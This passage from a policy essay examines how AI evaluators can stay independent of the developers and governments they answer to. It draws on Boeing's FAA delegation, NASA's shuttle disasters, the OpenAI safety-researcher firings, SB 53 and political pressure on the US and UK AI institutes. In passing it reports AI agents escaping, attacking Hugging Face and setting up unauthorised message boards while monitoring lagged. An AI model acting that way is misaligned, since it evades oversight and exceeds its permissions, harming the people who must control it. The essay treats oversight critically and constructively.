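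Koivula and Tlaie note that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets out when independent assessments are necessary. The developer finds and appoints the evaluators, and they agree on payment between themselves. A developer is exempt if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and cannot appoint anybody suitable. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The exemption is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but a developer that offered poor access and a strict confidentiality clause might find that nobody suitable applied. Requiring it to publish the terms it offered would help others see why it found nobody.

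The White House accord's promise of an outside auditor or evaluator is voluntary, so each company presumably picks its own and arranges the payment. Anthropic could say that Faculty fulfills the promise, and OpenAI could say the same of Apollo Research. Faculty sells Anthropic's product, but there are no reports that Apollo sells OpenAI's.

Under Amodei's much stronger proposal, models above a certain amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model it judged too dangerous based on the results. The tester would be either a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

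Compulsory testing would stop developers from avoiding an unwelcome evaluator by releasing a model untested, which is now their easiest way to do so. It would also give them more to gain from a lenient verdict, since a bad one could keep a product off the market. If developers could choose among the authorised organisations, those organisations would probably face more pressure than they do today. Regulators could publish ratings of the organisations' accuracy, which would at least expose a developer that always hired the least accurate. Assigning the evaluator and collecting a fixed fee from the developer would go further, and would come closest to what worked in Gujarat. But the government would then decide who examines each model, so an evaluator that wanted more work would have to please the government.

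## Evaluators employed by the company they assess

Employees have more to lose than outside evaluators if they write a harsh report. They risk their salary, a promotion and perhaps their career, rather than just the next assignment. AI developers still rely heavily on their own staff to test their models. American aircraft manufacturers have done something similar for decades with the government's permission, and some of their employees are legally required to act for the regulator even when their employer objects.

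### Boeing staff who certify for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for approving each new airliner design and each finished aircraft, which is more work than its own inspectors could do. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, it lets some companies do part of the checking on its behalf:

1. The FAA writes the safety standards and authorises a manufacturer to set up a unit that applies them.
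2. The manufacturer picks employees for the unit. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member.
3. A unit member compares a design or a finished aircraft with the standards and decides, for the FAA, whether it complies.
4. If it does, the unit can issue the certificate. For a finished aircraft this is the airworthiness certificate, the last stage of production.
5. The FAA inspects and audits the company's work, and can take the power back.

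The FAA (2026) calls Boeing's unit "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA", but its members are still on Boeing's payroll. Before Boeing set up the unit in 2009, the FAA chose individual Boeing engineers to act for it, and they reported to the FAA. Under the new system, Boeing chose the engineers and they reported to Boeing managers, so people acting with the government's authority depended on the company for their careers.

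In November 2016, when the 737 MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its employees who represented the FAA. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it does not prove that anyone approved something unsafe. But Boeing had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, and employees afraid of reporting pressure may also have been reluctant to admit it in their employer's survey.

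In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the aircraft's new flight-control software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee also found that several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this and that none of them told the FAA. Investigators later blamed the software for crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia that killed 346 people. The employees could have kept quiet without being ordered to. Their colleagues treated the test result as an engineering matter for Boeing, and they may have come to see it that way themselves.

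### Interference after Congress banned it

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made it illegal for a supervisor at a company that builds large airliners to interfere with a unit member's work. Interference includes threats, harassment, and assigning duties that conflict with the member's work for the FAA. The rule on conflicting duties is more interesting for AI companies, because a manager can weaken a tester's work just by assigning the tester something more urgent.

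The Act also set up a panel of experts, which reported in February 2024. By then Boeing had reorganised the unit's management to give other managers fewer chances to interfere. The panel thought this was an improvement. But Boeing still employed the unit's members, and the panel found that it could still retaliate against them, particularly through their pay and their ranking for furloughs.

The FAA (2025) found that, around the same time, a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressured a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. Congress had tried to prevent this kind of pressure. The FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319, the most the law allowed, for this and hundreds of other violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Some of the violations concerned the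 panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

Boeing paid the fine in full in January 2026, but the public learned of the payment only that September, when Reuters published *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had investigated Boeing, had earlier called the fine inadequate and said the company could absorb such sums as a cost of business.

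A rough calculation supports him. If an airline owes Boeing $30 million on delivery of an aircraft, and Boeing could earn 6 per cent a year on that money, each month's delay costs Boeing $150,000. Holding back 21 aircraft for a month would then cost slightly more than the whole fine. The $30 million and the 6 per cent are invented, and the calculation leaves out the damage an accident would do to Boeing. But a manager with a delivery target will feel the delay this month, and the accident may never happen.

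The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of poor production quality. In September 2025, the month it proposed the fines, it let Boeing issue some of them again. Boeing's unit and the FAA's inspectors issued certificates in alternate weeks, and over eight months their findings were comparable. The FAA restored Boeing's full authority on 20 July 2026. Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that government inspectors would now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

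Alternating weeks between Boeing's staff and the FAA is a clever way to check insiders, and an AI developer could copy it by having outside evaluators handle every second model update. It is weaker than the back-checks in Gujarat, where a second team measured the same plant. Boeing's staff and the FAA looked at different aircraft, so a unit member could have missed a fault that no government inspector would see. Everyone also knew about the comparison, which probably encouraged managers to leave the unit alone. Similar averages over eight months reveal little about a single week when a delivery is late and somebody pressures an inspector.

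### NASA's engineers and the schedule

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was much colder than for any earlier launch, and they feared that the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints would be too stiff to work. NASA managers objected angrily on a conference call, and one asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's people left the call to confer, and a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then agreed to recommend the launch, without a vote from the engineers who had done the analysis. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

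The presidential commission on the accident concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice to accommodate a major customer. Lund's explanation is more useful to anyone who designs evaluations. He said that Thiokol was used to proving that a launch was safe, but that evening it was trying to prove that the launch would fail, and it could not. The engineers had the same charts before and after the break. Under the usual burden of proof, their uncertainty would have been a reason to wait.

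The commission also found that the safety offices at two NASA centres reported to the organisations whose work they were supposed to check. NASA set up a new safety office at headquarters, but the shuttle programme still paid for much of its own safety work.

In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but mission managers did not pursue the request. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, again killing seven people. NASA had been working to complete part of the International Space Station by a fixed date in February 2004, and some managers had a screensaver that counted down to it.

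The board that investigated the Columbia accident thought safety staff needed independence from the shuttle programme as well as more courage. The programme could waive its own technical requirements, and had more than 3,000 waivers in force for parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle. More than a third of these had not been reviewed in ten years. The board proposed an independent technical authority that would own the requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, so its budget would not depend on launching, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

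NASA at first stayed fairly close to this. It made its chief engineer the technical authority, and he gave senior engineers warrants to make decisions about particular systems. Within a few years it switched to the more dispersed arrangement it still uses, with separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. Most of them work through NASA's field centres. Their authority comes from the head of NASA, and the programme they oversee does not fund them.

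NASA adopted the separate funding the Columbia board proposed, but not the single body with no other interests. A centre's director oversees technical authorities and also needs work from the programmes to keep the centre's staff employed. A programme manager who disagrees with a technical authority can sometimes carry on at the programme's own risk while the dispute goes to their superiors. This compromise has advantages, because engineers at a centre know the hardware, and a separate authority might have lost touch with it after some years. But an engineer who refuses colleagues a waiver may still have to ask them for help soon afterwards.

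### Reporting lines at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different parts of the company, reviews the results of dangerous-capability tests and recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, the company's leadership can accept or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. Under the first version, from December 2023, the leadership appointed the group's members for renewable one-year terms. A member who wanted a second year therefore needed the approval of the people whose launches the group was reviewing. Canada's director of public prosecutions avoids this problem by serving a single seven-year term.

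Anthropic gives much of this work to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the thresholds in its safety policy. In October 2024 it appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, to the role. A co-founder would be hard to intimidate and can speak to the board as an equal. But Kaplan presumably owns a large stake in the company, and a chief science officer helps direct the research that produces the models. NASA made a version of this mistake when it let the shuttle programme waive its own requirements.

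The policy Anthropic adopted that month also promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of it to the officer, and protection from retaliation. Complaints about the officer's own conduct could go to the board, which is a sensible precaution. These measures help less when nobody has broken the policy. For example, a tester might think a model is over a threshold, and a manager might decide that it is not, using a defensible reading of the wording. Because the manager's decision doesn't breach the policy, the tester has only a disagreement to report.

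Most people who test models rank well below these officials. Their managers decide what they are paid, what they work on next and when the tests must end. They often have shares, and normally lose any unvested ones if the company dismisses them. Someone with $2 million of unvested shares has far more to lose from an argument with a manager than a Boeing inspector does.

Deadlines can affect internal evaluators' work even if nobody disputes their verdicts. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by members of Congress, which was based on reporting by The New York Times and is described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*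 (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay of the attack and said they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The replay was an easier test than the original attack because the monitors' designers knew what had happened, but the result still suggests that the two employees were worried about something the company could have fixed.

A developer could give its testers some of the protection that the Columbia board wanted for engineers. The safety committee of the company's board could set the testing team's annual budget, approve its leader's pay, and fix a minimum testing period before anyone chose a release date. It could also require its own consent before the company dismissed a tester or moved one to other work during an evaluation. None of this needs a new law. However, part-time directors may not have enough time or knowledge to notice when a manager is asking for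 consent on a pretext.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research in their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so his job included helping outsiders examine his employer.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni had been arguing inside OpenAI against new designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. He says he discussed a proposal on this with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI allowed him to talk about it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. METR had hired Greenblatt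 as a contractor to help with the Hugging Face logs.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspect. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. About a week later the company called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

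Korbak wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property.

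OpenAI told Wang, by contrast, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

OpenAI rejects this version. In its first statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, the company said an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. On 9 October its research leaders added, in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. They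 said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings, and that it did not object to Wang's access to the inbox itself.

Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. OpenAI has reason to protect its model designs, and Anthropic also keeps the architecture of its models from METR. OpenAI had also tolerated a lot of open criticism. On 10 September Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans, and the next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. If the company had simply wanted to punish public dissent, it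 could have done so then.

OpenAI has not publicly identified a document or message that any of the researchers should not have shared. Confidentiality may explain its public silence, but it is a weaker reason for not giving the researchers a written explanation. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They limit what a thief can read, but they also destroy evidence that could show whether Korbak broke the rules.

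Whichever account is true, the people who still work at OpenAI know that the company dismissed its main contact with METR, and that he says nobody told him which conversation was the problem. The cautious response is to say less to METR. Balesni told CNBC that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as fearing that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Both are in a dispute with the company, but the fear they describe would be reasonable. The benefits judges in *Heckler* also worked out for themselves which decisions brought extra scrutiny.

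Embedded evaluators rely partly on employees to speak openly. METR's investigators learned from OpenAI researchers, not from the transcripts in their sample, that models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since May. An employee who expected to get into trouble for telling them might well have left that out.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. The rules could list off-limits subjects, such as model architecture, and allow employees to discuss everything else. The company could also provide an approved channel that keeps all messages, with the archive held by its lawyers or a neutral third party. Investigators could open the archive if they had specific grounds to suspect a leak, but managers could not browse it to see who had complained about them. With such a channel, the dispute over Signal would have been much easier to resolve,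 because someone could have read the messages.

OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. After two such disputes, a written rule on what staff may share with safety researchers seems worth the trouble.

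### After the dismissals

The three researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies on 8 October. It urged the company not to use the dismissals as a "pretext for stepping away" from outside auditors, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, and so far it has not abandoned METR. The company published the results of the summer pilot two weeks after the letter and signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. Those agreements let OpenAI control which employees some of the evaluators can talk to, so the worry about frank conversations remains.

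On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman asking him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They asked what the three had disclosed, to whom, and why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They requested answers by 13 November. Members of the minority party can't force a company to answer a letter, but Altman would find it awkward to refuse the promise, because his research leaders say OpenAI already doesn't fire people for sharing safety information.

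California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the escape of its agents. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. No court has tested the allegations, which do not concern the dismissals. But the lawsuit could oblige OpenAI to produce internal warnings like the two that executives reportedly brushed aside. According to the complaint, OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

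That complaint is consistent with *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), which argues that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The main exception is employees who speak out, and they can do so only if they can accept the consequences.

### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, legally protects some of these employees. It covers people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at a frontier developer, which would include most internal evaluators. A developer may not forbid them to report certain dangers or punish them for doing so. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

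Under SB 53, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken that law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law ties catastrophic risk to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an evaluator whose company published the opposite of what the tests found could probably report it as a violation.

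Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and tell directors and officers about reports at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule is valuable because usually only the company has the records.

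SB 53 leaves out much of what happens in an ordinary evaluation. The list of people to whom an employee can report does not include METR, other researchers or journalists. An employee who tells an embedded evaluator about a disabled monitor is therefore not protected by the law for that conversation, even if the company invited the evaluator to ask. The law also does not cover contractors, who do a good deal of testing. It would help someone who objects to a shortened test only if the objection concerns a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. A tester may be right to worry that four days is too short to know whether a model is dangerous, but still have no specific danger to report.

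It is uncertain how SB 53 would apply to the three OpenAI researchers. Balesni's discussions with a board member and an executive might count as protected reports if they concerned a danger large enough for the law to cover. The messages to Greenblatt almost certainly would not. A court would have to decide whether any protected reports contributed to Balesni's dismissal. OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising concerns, but it has not denied that his contact with Greenblatt played a part.

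A developer could close the largest gap by promising its employees, in a written contract, that anything they tell an authorised evaluator within the agreed scope has the same protection as a report to the attorney general. The evaluator's contract could contain the same promise, so that an evaluator such as METR could object if the company broke it.

### Whether insiders should evaluate at all

Employees often know about a danger first. The unit member at Boeing had already determined that the aircraft did not comply, Thiokol's engineers had the evidence about cold seals, and two people at OpenAI had noticed the poor monitoring months before the attack that METR investigated. These examples are a somewhat misleading sample, because inquiries and journalists look for the warnings that turned out to be right. Companies must also have received many mistaken ones, and managers could never launch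 anything if they waited until no employee was worried.

Removing insiders from evaluation would also lose their practical advantages. They can test a model while it is still in training, when it is easier to fix, and can read logs without a contract. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, whereas an employee could have followed it for months. Insiders also know the jargon and which systems tend to break.

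Evaluators employed by the company they assess are vulnerable because the company can influence them in many ways, most of which leave no trace. A manager can change a deadline, a bonus or next year's assignment without mentioning a verdict. Rules against interference work best on crude behaviour, such as the pressure to sign off a 737 MAX, and even in that case the FAA could act only because the incident came to light. At least four Boeing employees stayed silent about a test pilot's reaction time, and they would not have noticed any interference to report.

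It therefore seems better to let insiders find the evidence and write the first verdict, but not to base decisions with serious consequences on that verdict alone. If an internal report goes first to the manager responsible for the launch, it may come back with softer wording, and nobody else will know it changed. A developer could instead have its testers send the draft to the manager, the board's safety committee and an embedded evaluator at the same time. The manager could still dispute the draft, correct mistakes and add comments, but the committee and the evaluator would already have the original.

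The evaluators' findings would have to go to people with no stake in the launch. In the Challenger case, Thiokol's engineers sent their first recommendation outside the company, but it went to NASA managers who wanted to fly. The officials above those managers made the final decision to launch without knowing that Thiokol had originally advised against it.

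## Government orders to public evaluators

A developer cannot dismiss civil servants or set their pay, so public evaluators avoid most of the pressures that company employees face. UK AISI has argued that independent evaluators often have legitimacy because they lack conflicts of interest, and that state evaluators can add national security expertise. But a government can have its own interest in an evaluation's result. Ministers may prefer a reassuring result if they want AI companies to invest, or an alarming one if they want support for a new law.

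### Two institutes without a statute

The Biden administration set up the American centre as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). He kept the institute, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The article calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but no statute establishes that independence. In July a Republican congressman, Jay Obernolte, was still calling for a law to make the centre a permanent part of its parent institute, NIST, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping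 Down*.

The centre's director needs no Senate confirmation and has no fixed term. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, held the job for four days in April 2026. The Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after it realised where he had worked. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. A former employee of a developer may well have a conflict of interest, but the usual remedy is to keep that person away from the developer's models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official said the department had always seen Fall's appointment as temporary. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

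UK AISI is part of a government department and has no separate legal identity. In July 2026 Andy Burnham abolished the science department on his first day as prime minister and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which works closely with him. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so she helps run the body that measures AI's dangers and advises on how to respond to them.

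British evaluators have some legal protection as civil servants. A 2010 Act requires a civil service code of conduct, under which officials must base their advice on evidence and must not ignore inconvenient facts. A minister who asked UK AISI to change a result would be asking its staff to break the code, and they could complain to the Civil Service Commission. But the code does not require anyone to publish results. A freedom-of-information request is also unlikely to obtain an unpublished evaluation in either country, because both exempt trade secrets and much internal advice.

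Parliament has only indirect access to the institute. By long-standing convention, civil servants who appear before a committee of MPs speak on behalf of their ministers and under their direction. In September 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and trade committee, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when members were away. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He copied the letter to a minister, but there is no sign that a minister caused the delay.

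### Washington and the British testers

The most serious restriction on UK AISI in 2026 came from the US government. In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

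The request was apparently not a legal order, though it had the effect of a block. The administration is not known to have cited a statute or threatened a penalty. But three months earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models and taken nearly three weeks to lift them, so the company had good reason to treat the request as more than advice. KEYT contrasted those binding controls with a White House request to OpenAI in the same month to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

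A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The concern is reasonable because a model that is good at finding software flaws could expose ones that nobody has fixed yet. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, it was general guidance, but the administration had not published it, and British officials had no say in it.

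The known effect was small. UK AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, the first time it had missed an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told Byrne that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic appeared to be following the White House's request but did not confirm that it was. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

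The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and American developers could again give Britain early access. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named Gemini 4 Argon, a model from Google, which was not among the companies in the original reports. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites the Telegraph as reporting that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Asked whether the change would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

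UK AISI reached no conclusion about Mythos 5.1 before the launch because it had no model to test. Nobody had told it what to conclude, so a British law banning ministers from instructing the institute would have made no difference. A law requiring developers to provide their models before selling them in Britain might have helped, but an American export-control order could still have stopped the developers from complying.

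### New priorities and altered results

Other directives changed what the two institutes looked for. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, gave UK AISI its present name and a new team on criminal misuse, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An elected government is entitled to change priorities in this way, and Kyle announced the change openly and did not aim it at any model or result. The press release announcing it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow, so the department was seeking help from a company whose models its own staff tested.

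American changes followed a similar pattern. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the goals in its agreement with outside scientists and told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". When Lutnick renamed the institute that June, he directed it towards national security and asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The second task is harder to combine with evaluation, because a foreign regulator could use a report that an American model is dangerous to justify a new rule.

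In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House also told CAISI to study Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. Two months later, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated such talking points about four times as often as the American models it tested. CAISI put the same questions to both groups, so the comparison may be fair. But the administration chose which country's models to examine and what fault to look for, and it did not ask for a similar test of whether American models repeat the US government's talking points.

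Selective publication can do more damage than selective testing. Suppose a public evaluator tests five American and five Chinese models and finds serious faults in two of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, every report is accurate, but readers will know of two faulty Chinese models and no faulty American ones. In 2024 the American institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2026, NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentioned assessments only of Chinese models. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The reason is not public, and could be an order, a staff shortage or something else.

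The same article, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the findings. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Both could happen, but informal reporting is a bad sign because, as in *Accardi*, staff could learn what their superiors hope to hear without receiving an order that anyone could later cite.

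There is no public evidence that either government has told its evaluators to change a verdict. Evaluators may still find it awkward to contradict a decision their superiors have already announced. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners before the administration had finished its framework for testing such models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In the Anthropic case, the Commerce Department imposed the restrictions and also employs CAISI's testers. Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that the company had addressed the government's concerns, so a tester who disagreed with either the restrictions or the announcement would have been contradicting the head of their own department.

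A prime minister can also publicise a verdict that suits him. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and cited a letter from UK AISI's directors. They wrote that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though they remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon. Publication was welcome, and the published text included the directors' doubts. But a letter that undermined his plans for an international agreement might have stayed private, and the public would not have known to ask for it.

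### Inspectors general

American inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and misconduct inside government departments. The Inspector General Act of 1978 places each inspector general under the "general supervision" of the department's head. The head can discuss priorities with the inspector and complain about a report, but may not prevent the inspector from starting, carrying out or completing an audit or investigation.

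Exceptions apply to some departments that handle sensitive matters, including defence, justice, homeland security and the Treasury. The defence secretary, for instance, can stop an investigation to protect national security, but the inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must then give Congress the reasons. Ordinary reports go to Congress through the head of the department, who can attach comments but cannot rewrite the findings. The head must pass on reports of especially serious problems within seven days.

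These rules would suit a public AI evaluator quite well. A commerce secretary could ask CAISI to focus on cyberattacks in a given year but could not end a test on the grounds that its early results were alarming. If a test threatened to reveal a military secret, the secretary could stop it and explain why to a congressional committee in private.

The weak point in the independence of inspectors general is that the president can dismiss them. Since 2022, the law has required 30 days' notice to Congress, with detailed reasons for each dismissal. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities", without giving Congress the notice or the detailed reasons. Eight sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that he had broken the law. She did not reinstate them,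 because he could then have given the notice, waited 30 days and dismissed them again.

The dismissals did not require anyone to stop an investigation, so they did not test the rule against doing so. The inspectors' offices also stayed open, and their staff could carry on with their cases. But any successor knows that a president can remove an inspector general unlawfully and that a court might not reverse the removal. Notice to Congress can embarrass a president who minds being asked for reasons, but it otherwise gives an inspector little protection.

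### The labour statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces America's employment figures, reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates of job growth for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. The Senate had confirmed her the year before for a four-year term, but the law allows the president to end that term early.

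Revisions happen mainly because some employers reply late. Large revisions are still a fair reason to question the bureau's methods, and it had been getting fewer survey responses. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and said the commissioner does not see the numbers until staff have finished them. Dismissing her therefore could not have corrected the figures, even if they had been wrong.

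Trump did not tell the bureau to report more jobs, and the July figures stayed on its website. Any effect would come later, when an official choosing between two defensible ways to adjust the data knows that one of them could get the commissioner fired. Statisticians at the bureau have some advantages that AI evaluators lack. Many of them work on the same figures, and they publish on dates fixed well in advance, so nobody can quietly withhold a bad month's figures. One dismissal could have a much larger effect at a small centre with an acting director and no publication schedule.

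A president can also send a message through the choice of a dismissed official's successor. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist who had criticised the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, to lead the bureau, and withdrew the nomination at the end of September 2025 after economists of different political views objected. That suggests Senate confirmation is useful even when the president can dismiss an official at will, but the director of CAISI does not need to be confirmed by the Senate.

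### What Congress may protect

The US Constitution gives executive power to the president, and the Supreme Court has long held that this normally includes the power to dismiss senior executive officials. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) it made an exception for members of expert commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission, whom Congress had protected from dismissal without cause. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) it made another for a subordinate official with limited duties. The Court has since narrowed both exceptions. In *Seila Law* (2020) it held that Congress could not give this protection to the single director of a powerful agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

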